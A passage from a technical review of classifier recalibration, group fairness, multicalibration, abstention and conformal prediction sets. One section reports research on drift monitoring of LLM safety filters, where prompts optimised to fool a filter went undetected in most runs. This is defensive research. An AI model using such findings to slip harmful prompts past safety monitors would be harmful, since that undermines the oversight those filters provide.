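A new calibrator can also worsen decisions that depend on a fixed threshold. Afrin and Shihab accepted any answer with a confidence of at least 0.5 and set a penalty of 0.5 for declining one. Platt scaling fitted on the other tasks cut the share of accepted answers from 74% to 37% and raised the average penalty from 0.51 to 0.73. Operators should therefore recheck the threshold whenever they change the calibrator.

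### Safety filters

Safety filters are classifiers that flag harmful prompts to a language model. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, studied four of them: a fine-tuned DeBERTa, Text-Moderation, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. The main experiment used constructed streams rather than live traffic, each with 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source, most of them harmful.

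A monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with scores from the start of the stream. With the 100-score window, it raised an alarm on average about 40 prompts after the change. In 87% of runs, it did not raise the alarm too early and raised none on a matching stream without a change. But an alarm does not mean the filter has become less accurate, because a filter that works well should score harmful prompts differently from harmless ones.

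A varied mix of harmless prompts can also set off the monitor. When Leong combined such prompts from several sources, including code and creative writing, the false alarm rate for DeBERTa rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Prompts optimised to fool DeBERTa received scores typical of harmless prompts, and the monitor missed them in 38 of 40 runs.

After an alarm, Leong tried to adapt the filters' prediction sets by weighting old labelled examples. The sets were meant to contain the right label 90% of the time. The table shows how often they did so when the new prompts were paraphrases of harmful ones.

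| Filter | Before the change | After it, not adapted | After it, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 40% | 79% |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 37% | 37% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89% | 18% | 19% |
| ShieldGemma | 92% | 19% | 20% |

Adaptation failed on three of the four filters for much the same reason as in the judge audit. Leong had only a few hundred prompts, each with between 768 and 4,096 hidden features, so a discriminator could separate old prompts from new ones perfectly. Every old example then received the same minimum weight, so the weighting had no effect.

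Compressing the features to 32 numbers broke this pattern. On real jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards), coverage rose from 56% to 89% for Llama Guard 3 and from 69% to 90% for ShieldGemma. Leong did not repeat this test on the paraphrases. The recovery may not carry over to other traffic, because the old labelled examples were all harmless and the new ones all harmful, and weighting harmless prompts cannot show how a filter errs on harmful ones.

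### Updating as labels arrive

An operator who receives labels one at a time need not wait for a large sample. Online Platt scaling adjusts $a$ and $b$ after every label. In its simplest form, it takes a small step that reduces log loss:

$$a \leftarrow a - \eta\,(q - o)\,z, \qquad b \leftarrow b - \eta\,(q - o)$$

Here $q$ is the corrected probability of disease, $o$ is 1 if the patient had the disease and 0 if not, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Suppose $a$ is 1, $b$ is 0, $\eta$ is 0.1 and a patient has a predicted risk of 0.9. For the next patient with the same logit, the risk falls to 0.84 if the first patient was healthy and rises to 0.905 if the first patient was sick. The rises balance the falls only when about 90% of such patients are sick. With a larger $\eta$, the correction adapts to changes faster but is also more affected by chance.

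This works for any kind of shift, but it can adapt only as fast as labels arrive. Kopanitsa's system C made 96,000 predictions over the study, and its labels took two to eight weeks to arrive. Before a patient's label could affect the calibrator, the system would have made roughly 2,000 to 10,000 more predictions.

Late labels can also bias recalibration if they arrive sooner for sick patients than for healthy ones. A transfer to intensive care enters the record at once, but "no transfer within 24 hours" becomes certain only after a day. An operator who used each label on arrival would see too many transfers at first and set everyone's predicted risk too high. It is safer to wait until 24 hours have passed for a whole group of patients before using any of their labels.

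Online label-shift adaptation avoids the delay by re-estimating class frequencies from each day's unlabelled outputs. In the label-shift example, 10% of the clinic's patients are sick. If the clinic saw 50 patients a day, one day's estimate would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Averaging over 30 days would reduce this to 2 points, but the estimate would then lag about two weeks behind any change. The method also treats every change in the outputs as a change in class frequencies. If missing laboratory results raised system B's scores, the method would estimate that sepsis had become more common and raise the predictions further.

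Privacy rules may prevent a hospital from sharing individual diagnoses. Luo and colleagues' method for private recalibration matches average confidence to accuracy, so a hospital only needs to share its count of correct predictions. Under differential privacy, the hospital adds random noise to the count so that no one patient's label has much influence on the result. At a common privacy setting ($\varepsilon = 1$), the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4 predictions, which is 0.14 percentage points of accuracy with 1,000 labels but 9 points with 16. With 16 labels, there is also a sampling error of about 10 points if the true accuracy is 80%. If 50 hospitals with similar calibration pooled 16 labels each, the privacy noise in their combined accuracy would be 1.3 points.

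### What field data cannot separate

A live classifier's predictions can stop matching the labels because the patients have changed or because the labels have been redefined. *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database* (2026) notes that its records, from 2010 to 2018, span a major revision of the definition of sepsis in 2016. If a new definition excluded half the cases doctors used to count, a model calibrated to the old one would predict twice as much sepsis as was recorded, even though the patients were the same. Recalibrating to the new labels would be right only if doctors also based treatment on the new definition.

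The classifier can also change the outcomes it predicts. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 100 patients each have a 40% risk of falling ill without treatment, and a hospital treats everyone whose predicted risk exceeds 30%. If treatment prevents half the cases, only 20 of these patients fall ill, and the model appears to overestimate risk twofold. Recalibrating on these outcomes would lower the predictions to 20%. The hospital would then stop treating such patients, and 40 in every 100 would fall ill.

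*Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* gives this effect as one reason a model can lose accuracy simply through use. HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* reports that Akhil Vaid and colleagues estimated its size with data from 130,000 critical-care admissions. In their scenarios, a mortality model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining on patients whose care it had influenced. When a hospital used two models at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023).

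The seven kidney-injury models cannot have caused their own drift, because they were only replayed and nobody treated patients on the basis of their predictions. Kopanitsa's systems were live, so they could have contributed to their own drift. Systems A and B prompted staff to act and had the largest shifts in intercept, which is what we would expect if early treatment had prevented some of the predicted outcomes. But they also had the largest increases in missing data, and system A's list of high-risk patients could have led doctors to transfer more of them to intensive care, which would have shifted the intercept in the opposite direction.

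A hospital could directly measure a classifier's effect on patient outcomes by hiding its scores from staff for a random sample of patients. Outcomes in that sample would show the risk without the classifier's influence, and the hospital could recalibrate on those patients alone. But the scores might have helped some of these patients, so hiding them is easier to justify for a new system of unproven benefit than for one that doctors already rely on.

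## Calibration across groups of people

An operator can recalibrate a classifier for a hospital's patients as a whole and still leave some of them with misleading probabilities. Suppose a two-class classifier makes predictions for 1,000 patients, each with a confidence of 0.8. It is correct for 660 of the 800 patients in group A (82.5%) and 140 of the 200 in group B (70%). Its overall accuracy is 80%, so its ECE is zero, but its confidence is 2.5 percentage points too low for group A and 10 points too high for group B.

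One shared temperature cannot correct both errors, because group A needs a temperature of 0.89 and group B one of 1.64. Lowering every confidence to 0.7 would calibrate group B but leave group A's confidence 12.5 points too low. If the two groups have identical logits, as in the logs from the two clinics, a calibrator that uses only logits will be off by at least 6.25 points for one group, no matter how many labels it has.

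A 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues, cited in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen, Devic and colleagues, 2024), found that scores for selecting high-risk patients were calibrated differently for different racial groups. When a hospital offers extra care to everyone whose score is above a threshold, equally sick people from different groups can have different chances of getting it.

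### Calibration and error rates

One definition of fair predictions requires calibration within each group. Another requires groups to have equal false-positive rates (the share of people without a condition whom the classifier flags) and equal false-negative rates (the share of people with the condition whom it misses).

The two definitions came into conflict in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Columbia University's lecture slides *Calibration and bias* (2023) give the false-positive rates as 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants, and the false-negative rates as 27% and 48% respectively. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending in both groups.

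Both findings can be true of the same score. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider three requirements: calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups for people who have the condition, and likewise for people who do not. They prove that a score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the condition is equally common in both groups. A score can meet them approximately only if one of these two cases approximately holds.

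The main idea takes one equation. Let $\mu$ be the frequency of the condition in a group (its base rate), $s_1$ the average score of people who have it, and $s_0$ the average score of those who do not. In a calibrated group, the overall average score equals the base rate:

$$\mu s_1 + (1-\mu)s_0 = \mu, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{s_0}{1-s_1} = \frac{\mu}{1-\mu}$$

If $s_0$ and $s_1$ are the same in both groups, the base rates must be the same too, unless the classifier is perfect. In that case $s_0 = 0$ and $s_1 = 1$, and we would be dividing by zero. The argument applies however the score is produced, whether by a neural network, a regression or a judge.

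Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derives a similar result for yes-or-no decisions. If $p$ is the base rate and PPV is the share of flagged people who have the condition, then

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Suppose a score flagged people with a PPV of 60% and a false-negative rate of 35% in both groups. Its false-positive rate would have to be 45% for Black defendants and 28% for white defendants.

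A simple example shows where the difference comes from. Suppose a classifier gives each patient in two groups of 1,000 a disease probability of either 0.8 or 0.2. It is calibrated in both groups and flags every patient who gets 0.8.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 35% |
| Patients with 0.8 | 500 (400 sick) | 250 (200 sick) |
| Patients with 0.2 | 500 (100 sick) | 750 (150 sick) |
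| False-positive rate | 100 of 500, or 20% | 50 of 650, or 7.7% |
| False-negative rate | 100 of 500, or 20% | 150 of 350, or 43% |

The probabilities mean the same thing in both groups, but a sick patient is twice as likely to go unflagged in group B as in group A. The hospital could reduce group B's false-negative rate to 20% by also flagging a random 53% of the patients in that group with a predicted probability of 0.2. That would raise the group's false-positive rate to 57%.

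### How recalibration can widen the gaps

Label shift can create this conflict where none existed. Suppose half of each group is sick in the source population, and the classifier outputs 0.8 for 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones, as in the earlier label-shift example. If the share of group B that is sick then falls to 35%, the two groups still have equal error rates, but only 68% of the group B patients with an output of 0.8 are now sick.

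The log-ratio correction restores calibration in group B by changing predicted risks of 0.8 to 0.68 and 0.2 to 0.12. If the hospital treats everyone whose predicted risk exceeds 0.7, it will no longer treat anyone in group B. Group B's false-negative rate rises from 20% to 100%, while group A's stays at 20%. With a threshold of 0.5, no decision would change.

Whether the correction has done harm depends on the reason for the threshold. If treatment does more good than harm only above a risk of 70%, the old probabilities led the hospital to treat people it should not have. If the hospital picked 0.7 because that threshold caught 80% of sick patients in the source data, it needs a new one. The harm also depends on what happens to people who are flagged, since, as Chouldechova notes, a high-risk label brings a penalty in some uses of a score and help in others.

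Kleinberg and colleagues explain a drawback of giving up calibration. If a score of 0.8 means different things in two groups, anyone who uses the score has a reason to treat people with the same score differently depending on their group. They do not recommend one definition of fairness over another.

### Equalising one kind of error

In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) study keeping calibration while equalising only one kind of error across groups. They define the generalised false-positive rate as the average score of healthy people ($s_0$ above), and the generalised false-negative rate as one minus the average score of sick people ($1 - s_1$). They prove that an imperfect classifier can stay calibrated and equalise one of these rates, or one weighted sum of them, but cannot equalise two different rates or sums when base rates differ.

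Their method makes predictions worse for the group with the lower error. It replaces the individual scores of a random fraction of that group's members with the group's base rate, which keeps the group calibrated. If nobody can improve the original classifiers, no other calibrated solution has lower error rates.

In the table above, the generalised false-negative rate is 32% in group A and 46% in group B. To equalise them, the hospital would have to replace 76% of the scores in group A with 0.5. This would not benefit group B, and it would raise the generalised false-positive rate in group A from 32% to 46%. That rate is 25% in group B, so the gap in false-positive rates would grow from 7 points to 21.

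Pleiss and colleagues found the same side effect on an income dataset, where equalising false-negative rates between women and men widened the gap in false-positive rates. On heart disease data, the compromise did little harm because the classifier's weighted errors were already about equal for middle-aged and older adults. On COMPAS data, it was impossible because white defendants' false-positive rate was so much lower that even replacing all their scores with the base rate would not have raised it enough. Pleiss and colleagues suggest choosing either calibration or equal error rates, and say that better data or features for the worse-served group would help more.

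An operator who chooses equal error rates may still want to start from calibrated probabilities. In *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024), a procedure that adjusts decisions to meet a fairness criterion produced fairer classifiers when its input probabilities were calibrated.

### Recalibrating each group separately

An operator who knows each patient's group can fit a separate calibrator for each group. With enough labels, this corrects the opening example exactly, giving group A a confidence of 0.825 and group B a confidence of 0.70. Without labels, the operator can estimate each group's class frequencies from the classifier's outputs on that group, then apply the log-ratio correction to each group.

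Ziegler and Czyż tested the label-free version on 12,894 photographs of insects, half of them beetles. They divided the photographs at random into two groups with different shares of beetles, then applied Unsupervised Recalibration within each group. Recalibration never made the Brier score worse, and it helped most when the groups differed most. The random division satisfied the label shift assumption by design, so the test shows what the method can achieve under ideal conditions.

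The improvement came from better separation of the classes, which a calibrator shared by everyone cannot provide. Suppose a classifier with outputs of 0.8 and 0.2 is calibrated overall, but 70% of one group and 30% of another have the disease. Correcting for each group's disease rate changes 0.8 to 0.90 and 0.2 to 0.37 in the first group, and to 0.63 and 0.10 in the second. The Brier score falls from 0.160 to 0.143 because group membership is evidence about the disease.

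Ziegler and Czyż warn against the method in two situations. One is when the classifier is already biased for or against a group, perhaps because it uses features closely related to group membership or learned from tainted labels. For example, suppose half of group B is sick, as in the source. The classifier gives 0.8 to only 70% of the group's sick patients and 10% of its healthy ones, instead of the usual 80% and 20%. Its average output for the group is then 44%, 6 points too low.

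The share of group B patients with an output of 0.8 is then 40%. Under label shift, this share would be 50% if half the group were sick, so a method that assumes label shift estimates that only 33% are sick and lowers every output. The average probability falls to 33%, and the error grows from 6 points to 17. A group in which 33% of patients really were sick would produce the same outputs, so only labels from group B could show which explanation is right.

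In the other situation, predictions should not depend on the group. Ziegler and Czyż give the example of recalibrating university admissions tests by parental income. If students from richer families do better at university, the correction would favour a rich applicant over a poor one with the same test result. This might make the predictions more accurate, but it would defeat the purpose of a common test.

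### Who can use group membership

Many operators do not know which groups people belong to. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics with Probabilistic Protected Features* (Elzayn, Black and colleagues, 2023) reports that companies and US government agencies rarely hold complete individual data on race, and that legal or practical barriers often prevent them from collecting it. They still face pressure to measure disparities. In 2022, for example, Meta settled a lawsuit under the US Fair Housing Act by agreeing to build a system for measuring and reducing racial disparity in its advertising.

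An operator may be allowed to measure calibration by group but not to use a person's group to set their probability. Using a separate calibrator for each group gives different probabilities to people in different groups who have identical logits. An operator needs legal advice for the particular use and place before installing such calibrators.

For measurement, agencies and companies often estimate race from surnames and addresses. Such estimates can make a gap look too small or too large. Suppose group B makes up 80% of one neighbourhood and 20% of another of the same size, and a classifier's confidence is on average 8 points too high in the first and 2 points too high in the second. There are two simple ways to estimate the gap between group B and everyone else:

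- Weight each person by the probability of belonging to each group. This gives a gap of 3.6 points, which is right if the error depends only on the neighbourhood.
- Fit a straight line to the error as the probability of belonging to group B rises from 0 to 1. This gives 10 points, which is right if the error depends only on the group.

If both have an effect, and in the same direction, the true gap lies between the two estimates. Elzayn and colleagues prove this for a wide range of fairness measures and use a small sample with known group membership to check whether the condition holds. On voting data, their bounds were up to 5.5 times tighter than those of earlier methods.

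A network can also infer the group from its input. In *Beyond Invariance*, Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022) train a classifier to jointly predict the class and a second attribute, such as a demographic group. They calibrate it with bias-corrected temperature scaling, then use EM on unlabelled target inputs to estimate how common each combination of class and attribute is there. They adjust the predicted probabilities for these frequencies and sum them over the attribute to get the probability of each class. The operator needs group labels only for training, but the attribute still affects the predictions, which Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge may not be allowed in some applications.

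On CheXpert chest X-rays, the method did better than an unadapted network when the link between disease and attribute changed strongly. It also beat networks trained to ignore the attribute. These results are for AUC, which doesn't measure whether the probabilities were calibrated within each group.

### Multicalibration

People belong to many groups at once, and calibrating a classifier for women and for older patients separately does not guarantee calibration for older women. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires calibration within every group in a chosen collection, where the groups may overlap. Their algorithm starts from any existing classifier:

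1. Sort the predicted probabilities into bins, such as ten of equal width.
2. Look for a group and a bin in which the average prediction differs from the observed frequency by more than a set tolerance.
3. Shift the predictions of everyone in that group and bin by the difference.
4. Repeat until no such pair remains.

The operator saves the corrections as a list and applies them to new patients in the same order, as *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) describes. Each correction applies only to members of one group, so the operator also has to know which of these groups each new patient belongs to.

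Suppose a classifier gives each of 400 patients a disease probability of 0.5. Each row below represents 100 of these patients. The collection contains four groups: younger patients, older patients, men and women.

| Patients | Actually sick | Original | After correcting by age | After correcting by sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger men | 30% | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Younger women | 50% | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
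| Older men | 50% | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Older women | 70% | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The original probability is right on average for the whole population but wrong for all four groups. After the correction by age, older men and older women both have a probability of 0.6. Women with that probability are sick 70% of the time, so the algorithm raises theirs to 0.7. This is the right probability for older women, although nobody listed them as a group. With other numbers, the algorithm could stop before separating every combination of age and sex.

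*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) notes that every correction in this procedure lowers the squared error. The reduction equals the squared difference times the share of patients affected. In the example, the Brier score falls from 0.25 to 0.24 and then to 0.23. The score cannot fall below zero, so the procedure must eventually stop.

People still have to choose which groups to calibrate for. Hansen and colleagues point out that an imperfect classifier is nearly always miscalibrated for some group, such as the people it misclassifies. Correcting for every possible group would require a perfect classifier.

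### Protection when the mix of people changes

Calibration within groups can also protect against covariate shift, because it holds for any mix of the groups. If group B's share of patients in the opening example rises from 20% to 60% and nothing else changes, accuracy falls to 75%. Confidences of 0.825 for group A and 0.70 for group B would also average 75%, so average confidence would match accuracy without any data from the new population.

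Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, generalise this from groups to weighting functions. Let $p(x)$ be the predicted probability of an outcome, $Y$ be 1 if it happens and 0 if not, and $\mathcal{C}$ be a collection of functions. They require

$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}_S[\,c(X)\,(Y - p(X))\,]\,\bigr| \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } c \in \mathcal{C}$$

If $c$ is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, this limits the average error within the group. It is a weaker condition than full multicalibration, because it does not check each level of probability separately. Importance weighting with the density ratio $w$ gives the average error on the target:

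$$\mathbb{E}_T[\,Y - p(X)\,] = \mathbb{E}_S[\,w(X)\,(Y - p(X))\,]$$

If $w$ belongs to $\mathcal{C}$, the right-hand side is at most $\alpha$ in absolute value, so the average prediction on the target is within $\alpha$ of the true frequency. In the example, $w$ is 0.5 for group A and 3 for group B.

Kim and colleagues fit one predictor in advance that covers every target population whose density ratio is in the collection, so $w$ doesn't have to be estimated for each new population. A hospital with too few patients to estimate its own weights could use the predictor immediately. The collection has to be large enough to contain the ratio that later occurs, and nobody can check this beforehand.

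Their guarantee covers the average outcome in a population, which is enough to estimate how common a disease is but does not make each predicted probability reliable. Full multicalibration also requires the errors to cancel within each level of predicted probability. If they do so under the same weights, the classifier is calibrated on the target at every level. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) includes a theorem on how multicalibration carries over to unseen targets, and cites tests in which multicalibrated predictors matched or outperformed importance weighting, both overall and within subgroups. *HappyMap* (2023) extends the approach from averages to individual predictions and their uncertainty.

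This protection fails under concept shift, for example if a new drug halves the risk for patients in group B. The extension by Wu and colleagues covers such a shift only if the collection contains the joint density ratio of inputs and outcomes. An operator without target labels has little basis for choosing such a collection.

### When multicalibration helps

The theory does not establish how often an ordinary network needs the extra step. Hansen and colleagues ran multicalibration algorithms more than 40,000 times on five tabular datasets, then tested larger networks on images and text. They defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups for each dataset and compared the calibration error in the worst group, using a smoothed version of ECE.

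For small neural networks, multicalibration brought no significant improvement on most tabular datasets. It helped more on image and text data. For a Vision Transformer on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides, the original algorithm reduced the error in the worst group from 0.07 to 0.02. The table compares that algorithm with isotonic regression, which does not use group membership.

| Network and data | No correction | Isotonic regression | Original multicalibration algorithm |
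|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, health survey | 0.086 | 0.089 | 0.104 |
| DistilBERT, online comments | 0.060 | 0.032 | 0.043 |
| ResNet-56, product reviews | 0.094 | 0.078 | 0.047 |

On the online comments, most of the error seems to have been common to all groups, so one curve for everyone was enough. On the product reviews, multicalibration did better, but accuracy fell by nearly two points because part of the training data was used for the correction. The health survey result may understate how well the algorithm works. Its figures on that survey are identical for all six types of model that Hansen and colleagues tried, which suggests that, under the chosen setting, all the data was used for correction and none for training the models.

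The method is generally short of data. The number of labels that guarantees a given maximum error $\alpha$ grows in proportion to $1/\alpha^4$, so halving $\alpha$ takes 16 times as many labels. Hansen and colleagues also found the algorithms very sensitive to their settings. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to the binning, which rounds the predictions again at every step.

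In theory, ordinary training may be enough. If a slightly larger network could correct an error within a group, doing so would lower the training loss, so a network that has minimised its loss should have few such errors left. This argument applies to the source population and assumes idealised training. Hansen and colleagues studied how to divide a limited dataset between training and correction, so their results do not show whether multicalibration is worth applying before a shift. For an operator with a few hundred labels, isotonic regression or Platt scaling is the better first step, followed by a check of each group.

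### Auditing groups with few labels

The result of a calibration check depends on which groups it covers. Chouldechova cites early findings that PCRA, a risk score for people under US federal court supervision, was calibrated by race but not by gender.

Small groups are the hardest to check. Suppose the hospital in the opening example labels 50 of its 1,000 patients at random, about 40 from group A and 10 from group B. The classifier's true accuracy is 12.5 points higher for group A, but the standard error of the measured accuracy is 6 points for group A and 14 points for group B. In about one audit in five, the classifier would therefore appear more accurate for group B.

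Ji, Smyth and Steyvers (2020), in *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?*, found similar reversals when they drew 50 to 200 labels from real datasets. They also give an example in which the smaller group makes up 20% of the population, 20% of each group is positive, and the classifier detects 95% of positives in one group and 90% in the other. Estimating this 5-point difference to within one point, with 95% certainty, requires at least 96,000 labels, of which only 4% would belong to positive cases in the smaller group.

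Ji and colleagues get more from a small sample by fitting a three-parameter calibration curve to each group and assuming that all groups' parameters come from a shared distribution. The curve for a group with few labels therefore stays close to the others, but it can move away from them as the group gains labels. The curves turn the scores of unlabelled people into estimated outcomes, which makes the comparison between groups more precise. The method consistently reduced the error of this comparison on several datasets. However, if a small group's calibration differed sharply from that of the other groups, the method would hide the problem at least until more labels arrived.

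Checking many groups also makes it more likely that one will look miscalibrated by chance. If 15 separate groups each have 100 labelled patients with a confidence of 0.8, and the classifier is perfectly calibrated in all of them, the largest apparent error will still be about 8 percentage points on average. An operator who recalibrated the worst-looking group would often be correcting noise. The operator can guard against this by reporting an interval for each group's error, or by repeating the check on new labels before acting.

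An operator can also concentrate labels where they affect decisions. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) points out that with a fixed threshold, a classifier only has to place people on the correct side of it, so calibration elsewhere matters less. Suppose a hospital refers everyone with a predicted risk above 20%. If it labels 100 patients from group B whose predicted risk is close to 20%, it can measure the true frequency there with a standard error of 4 percentage points. Spreading the same labels evenly over ten bins would leave only 10 near the threshold, with a standard error of about 13 points. The hospital would need a separate random sample to estimate the group's error rates, because the concentrated sample leaves out most of the patients.

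## Abstaining and reporting uncertainty

Recalibration can change who gets a prediction. In an earlier example, a classifier gave 1,000 patients a confidence of 0.8 and was right for 82.5% of the 800 patients in group A and 70% of the 200 in group B. Suppose a hospital accepts any prediction with a confidence of at least 0.75 and passes the other cases to a doctor. Before recalibration, it accepts all 1,000 predictions. After recalibrating each group separately, it still accepts every prediction for group A, where the confidence is now 0.825, but passes every patient in group B to a doctor because the confidence there has fallen to 0.70.

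The accuracy of the accepted predictions rises from 80% to 82.5%. Whether group B gains depends on what happens to patients after the classifier abstains. If a doctor sees these patients the same day and is right for 90% of them, they gain more than anyone in group A. If they wait months for an appointment, they might have been better off with a prediction that was right 70% of the time.

### Refusing low-confidence cases

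Abstention means declining to predict when confidence is low. It usually makes the remaining predictions more accurate on average, but Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found that some groups benefit much less than others. They trained ordinary networks on five datasets in which one feature usually accompanies a label. On chest X-rays, for example, patients with fluid around the lungs often have a drain or other device. A network that learns to rely on the device will miss patients who have fluid but no device, and these may be the patients nobody has diagnosed or treated yet.

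Jones and colleagues formed a group for each combination of label and feature. The table shows what happened to the group with the lowest initial accuracy as the network abstained on more cases.

| Dataset | Task | Misleading feature | Accuracy of the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Blond hair or not | Gender | Fell |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | Sometimes rose, sometimes fell |
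| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lungs | Support device | Sometimes rose, sometimes fell |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment or not | Mention of Christianity | Sometimes rose, sometimes fell |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | Negation words | Rose slowly |

Average accuracy rose on all five datasets. On MultiNLI, when the network abstained on half of all cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 percentage points.

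The explanation lies in the distribution of margins. For two classes, Jones and colleagues measure confidence as half the log odds of the predicted class. The margin $m$ is this number if the prediction is right and minus this number if it is wrong. With a threshold $\tau$, the classifier refuses every case whose margin lies between $-\tau$ and $\tau$, so its accuracy on the rest is

$$A(\tau) = \frac{\Pr(m \ge \tau)}{\Pr(m \ge \tau) + \Pr(m \le -\tau)}$$

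Suppose the margins in three groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 but different means. A margin threshold of 1 corresponds to a confidence of 0.88.

| Mean margin | Accuracy on all cases | Share refused | Accuracy on accepted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1% | 48% | 95.6% |
| 0.25 | 59.9% | 67% | 68.2% |
| −0.25 | 40.1% | 67% | 31.8% |

Abstention helps the middle group, but the gap between the middle and top groups still grows from 24.2 to 27.4 points. Abstention harms the bottom group, because the network is more often confidently wrong there than confidently right. More generally, Jones and colleagues prove that refusing more cases raises a group's accuracy if it starts at 50% or above and lowers it if it starts below 50%. The proof applies to symmetric margin distributions whose cumulative distribution is log-concave up to the mean, a condition that bell curves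 meet.

They also compare each classifier with a hypothetical reference that makes the same numbers of right and wrong predictions but spreads them over the groups at random. If a tenth of the population were in the middle group and the rest were in the top group, the reference would be right on 84% of the accepted cases in the middle group, compared with 68% for the real classifier. On all five datasets, the real classifiers did substantially worse than the reference on the worst group.

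Recalibration does little to make abstention improve accuracy in the worst group. With two classes, a hospital that refuses a fixed share of cases would refuse the same patients at any temperature. It cannot use a separate calibrator for each group here, because the groups depend on the true label, which the hospital does not know. Jones and colleagues had more success with a training method that minimises the loss of the worst group. Refusing cases then raised accuracy in the worst group on every dataset, but the method requires group labels in training, and an operator with a frozen network cannot use it.

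### Groups with little data

A classifier can also abstain more often on a group simply because it has little data on that group. Suppose a lender estimates an applicant's chance of repaying from the records of similar borrowers, using Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary borrower who repaid and one who defaulted. The lender automatically approves applicants whose estimate is at least 0.92 and sends the others for manual review.

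An applicant from group A resembles 98 past borrowers, of whom 93 repaid, so the estimate is 94/100 = 0.94. An applicant from group B resembles only eight past borrowers. All eight repaid, but the estimate is 9/10 = 0.90, so the lender sends the applicant for review. If the second applicant had resembled 40 past borrowers, of whom 38 repaid, the estimate would have been 0.93.

The estimate of 0.90 can be well calibrated. If every repayment rate is equally likely before the lender sees any records, then after eight applicants have all repaid, the next will repay 90% of the time. Recalibration cannot raise the estimate, but more data could. Neural networks do not count records in this way, but some calibrators are designed to have a similar effect. For example, density-aware calibration lowers confidence as inputs get further from the training data, so it would tend to increase refusals for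 groups that the training data cover poorly.

*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) also finds that confidence-based abstention falls unequally on small subgroups. Its method uses data from the larger subgroups that a small one belongs to, and abstains only when the data contain enough evidence against both possible answers. For the applicant from group B, it could use the records of all borrowers with the same income and debts, which is reasonable if group B repays at a similar rate. *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (Schreuder and Chzhen, 2021) instead adjusts an existing classifier to meet chosen limits on abstention and unfairness. The adjustment needs only unlabelled data, but the result's accuracy still depends on the original classifier.

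### Prediction sets and equal coverage

A classifier can return a prediction set instead of refusing a case. The usual method, conformal prediction, gives each labelled example a score, such as one minus the probability of its true class. With 99 examples and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the set for a new case contains every class with a probability of at least 0.15. Probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 would produce a set of two classes.

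Coverage is the share of sets that contain the true class. The method guarantees at least 90% coverage on average for new cases from the same population, but coverage can be lower in some groups. In *With Malice Towards None*, Romano, Barber and colleagues (2019) propose equalized coverage, which requires the same coverage in every protected group. They achieve it by computing a separate threshold from each group's labelled examples.

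They tested this on a US survey of 15,656 people, with a neural network that predicted how much medical care each person used. The outcome is a number, so the network gave a range instead of a list of classes. With one threshold for everyone, the ranges were equally long and contained the true value for 92.0% of non-white people and 87.1% of white people. With a separate threshold for each group, coverage was 90.4% and 90.2%, but the ranges averaged 2.74 in length for non-white people and 3.15 for white people.

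Longer ranges are less useful, so giving them to one group could be unfair. Romano and colleagues reply that the difference in length shows decision-makers how much less certain the predictions are for that group, and may prompt them to collect more data or better features. *Equal Opportunity of Coverage in Fair Regression* (2023) instead proposes equal coverage across groups among people with the same outcome, and finds that this generally conflicts with equalized coverage.

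### Trials of prediction sets

Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, tested how these sets affect people's decisions. In pre-registered, randomised trials, 600 online participants did one of three tasks: naming a person's occupation from a photograph shown for one second, naming an occupation from a short biography, or recognising the emotion in a voice recording. Each task had 200 participants, split evenly between four conditions:

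- no help from a model
- sets with one threshold for everyone
- sets with a separate threshold for each group, to equalise coverage
- sets built to have a chosen average size, without a conformal guarantee

All the sets had a target coverage of 90%. After 20 practice questions, each participant answered 50 more, for a total of 30,000 responses. The groups were four age categories for the photographs, and women and men for the other two tasks.

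For each group, Cresswell and colleagues divided the odds of a right answer with sets by the odds without them, after adjusting for difficulty. The last two columns of the table show the largest of these odds ratios divided by the smallest, so a value of 1 means every group benefited equally.

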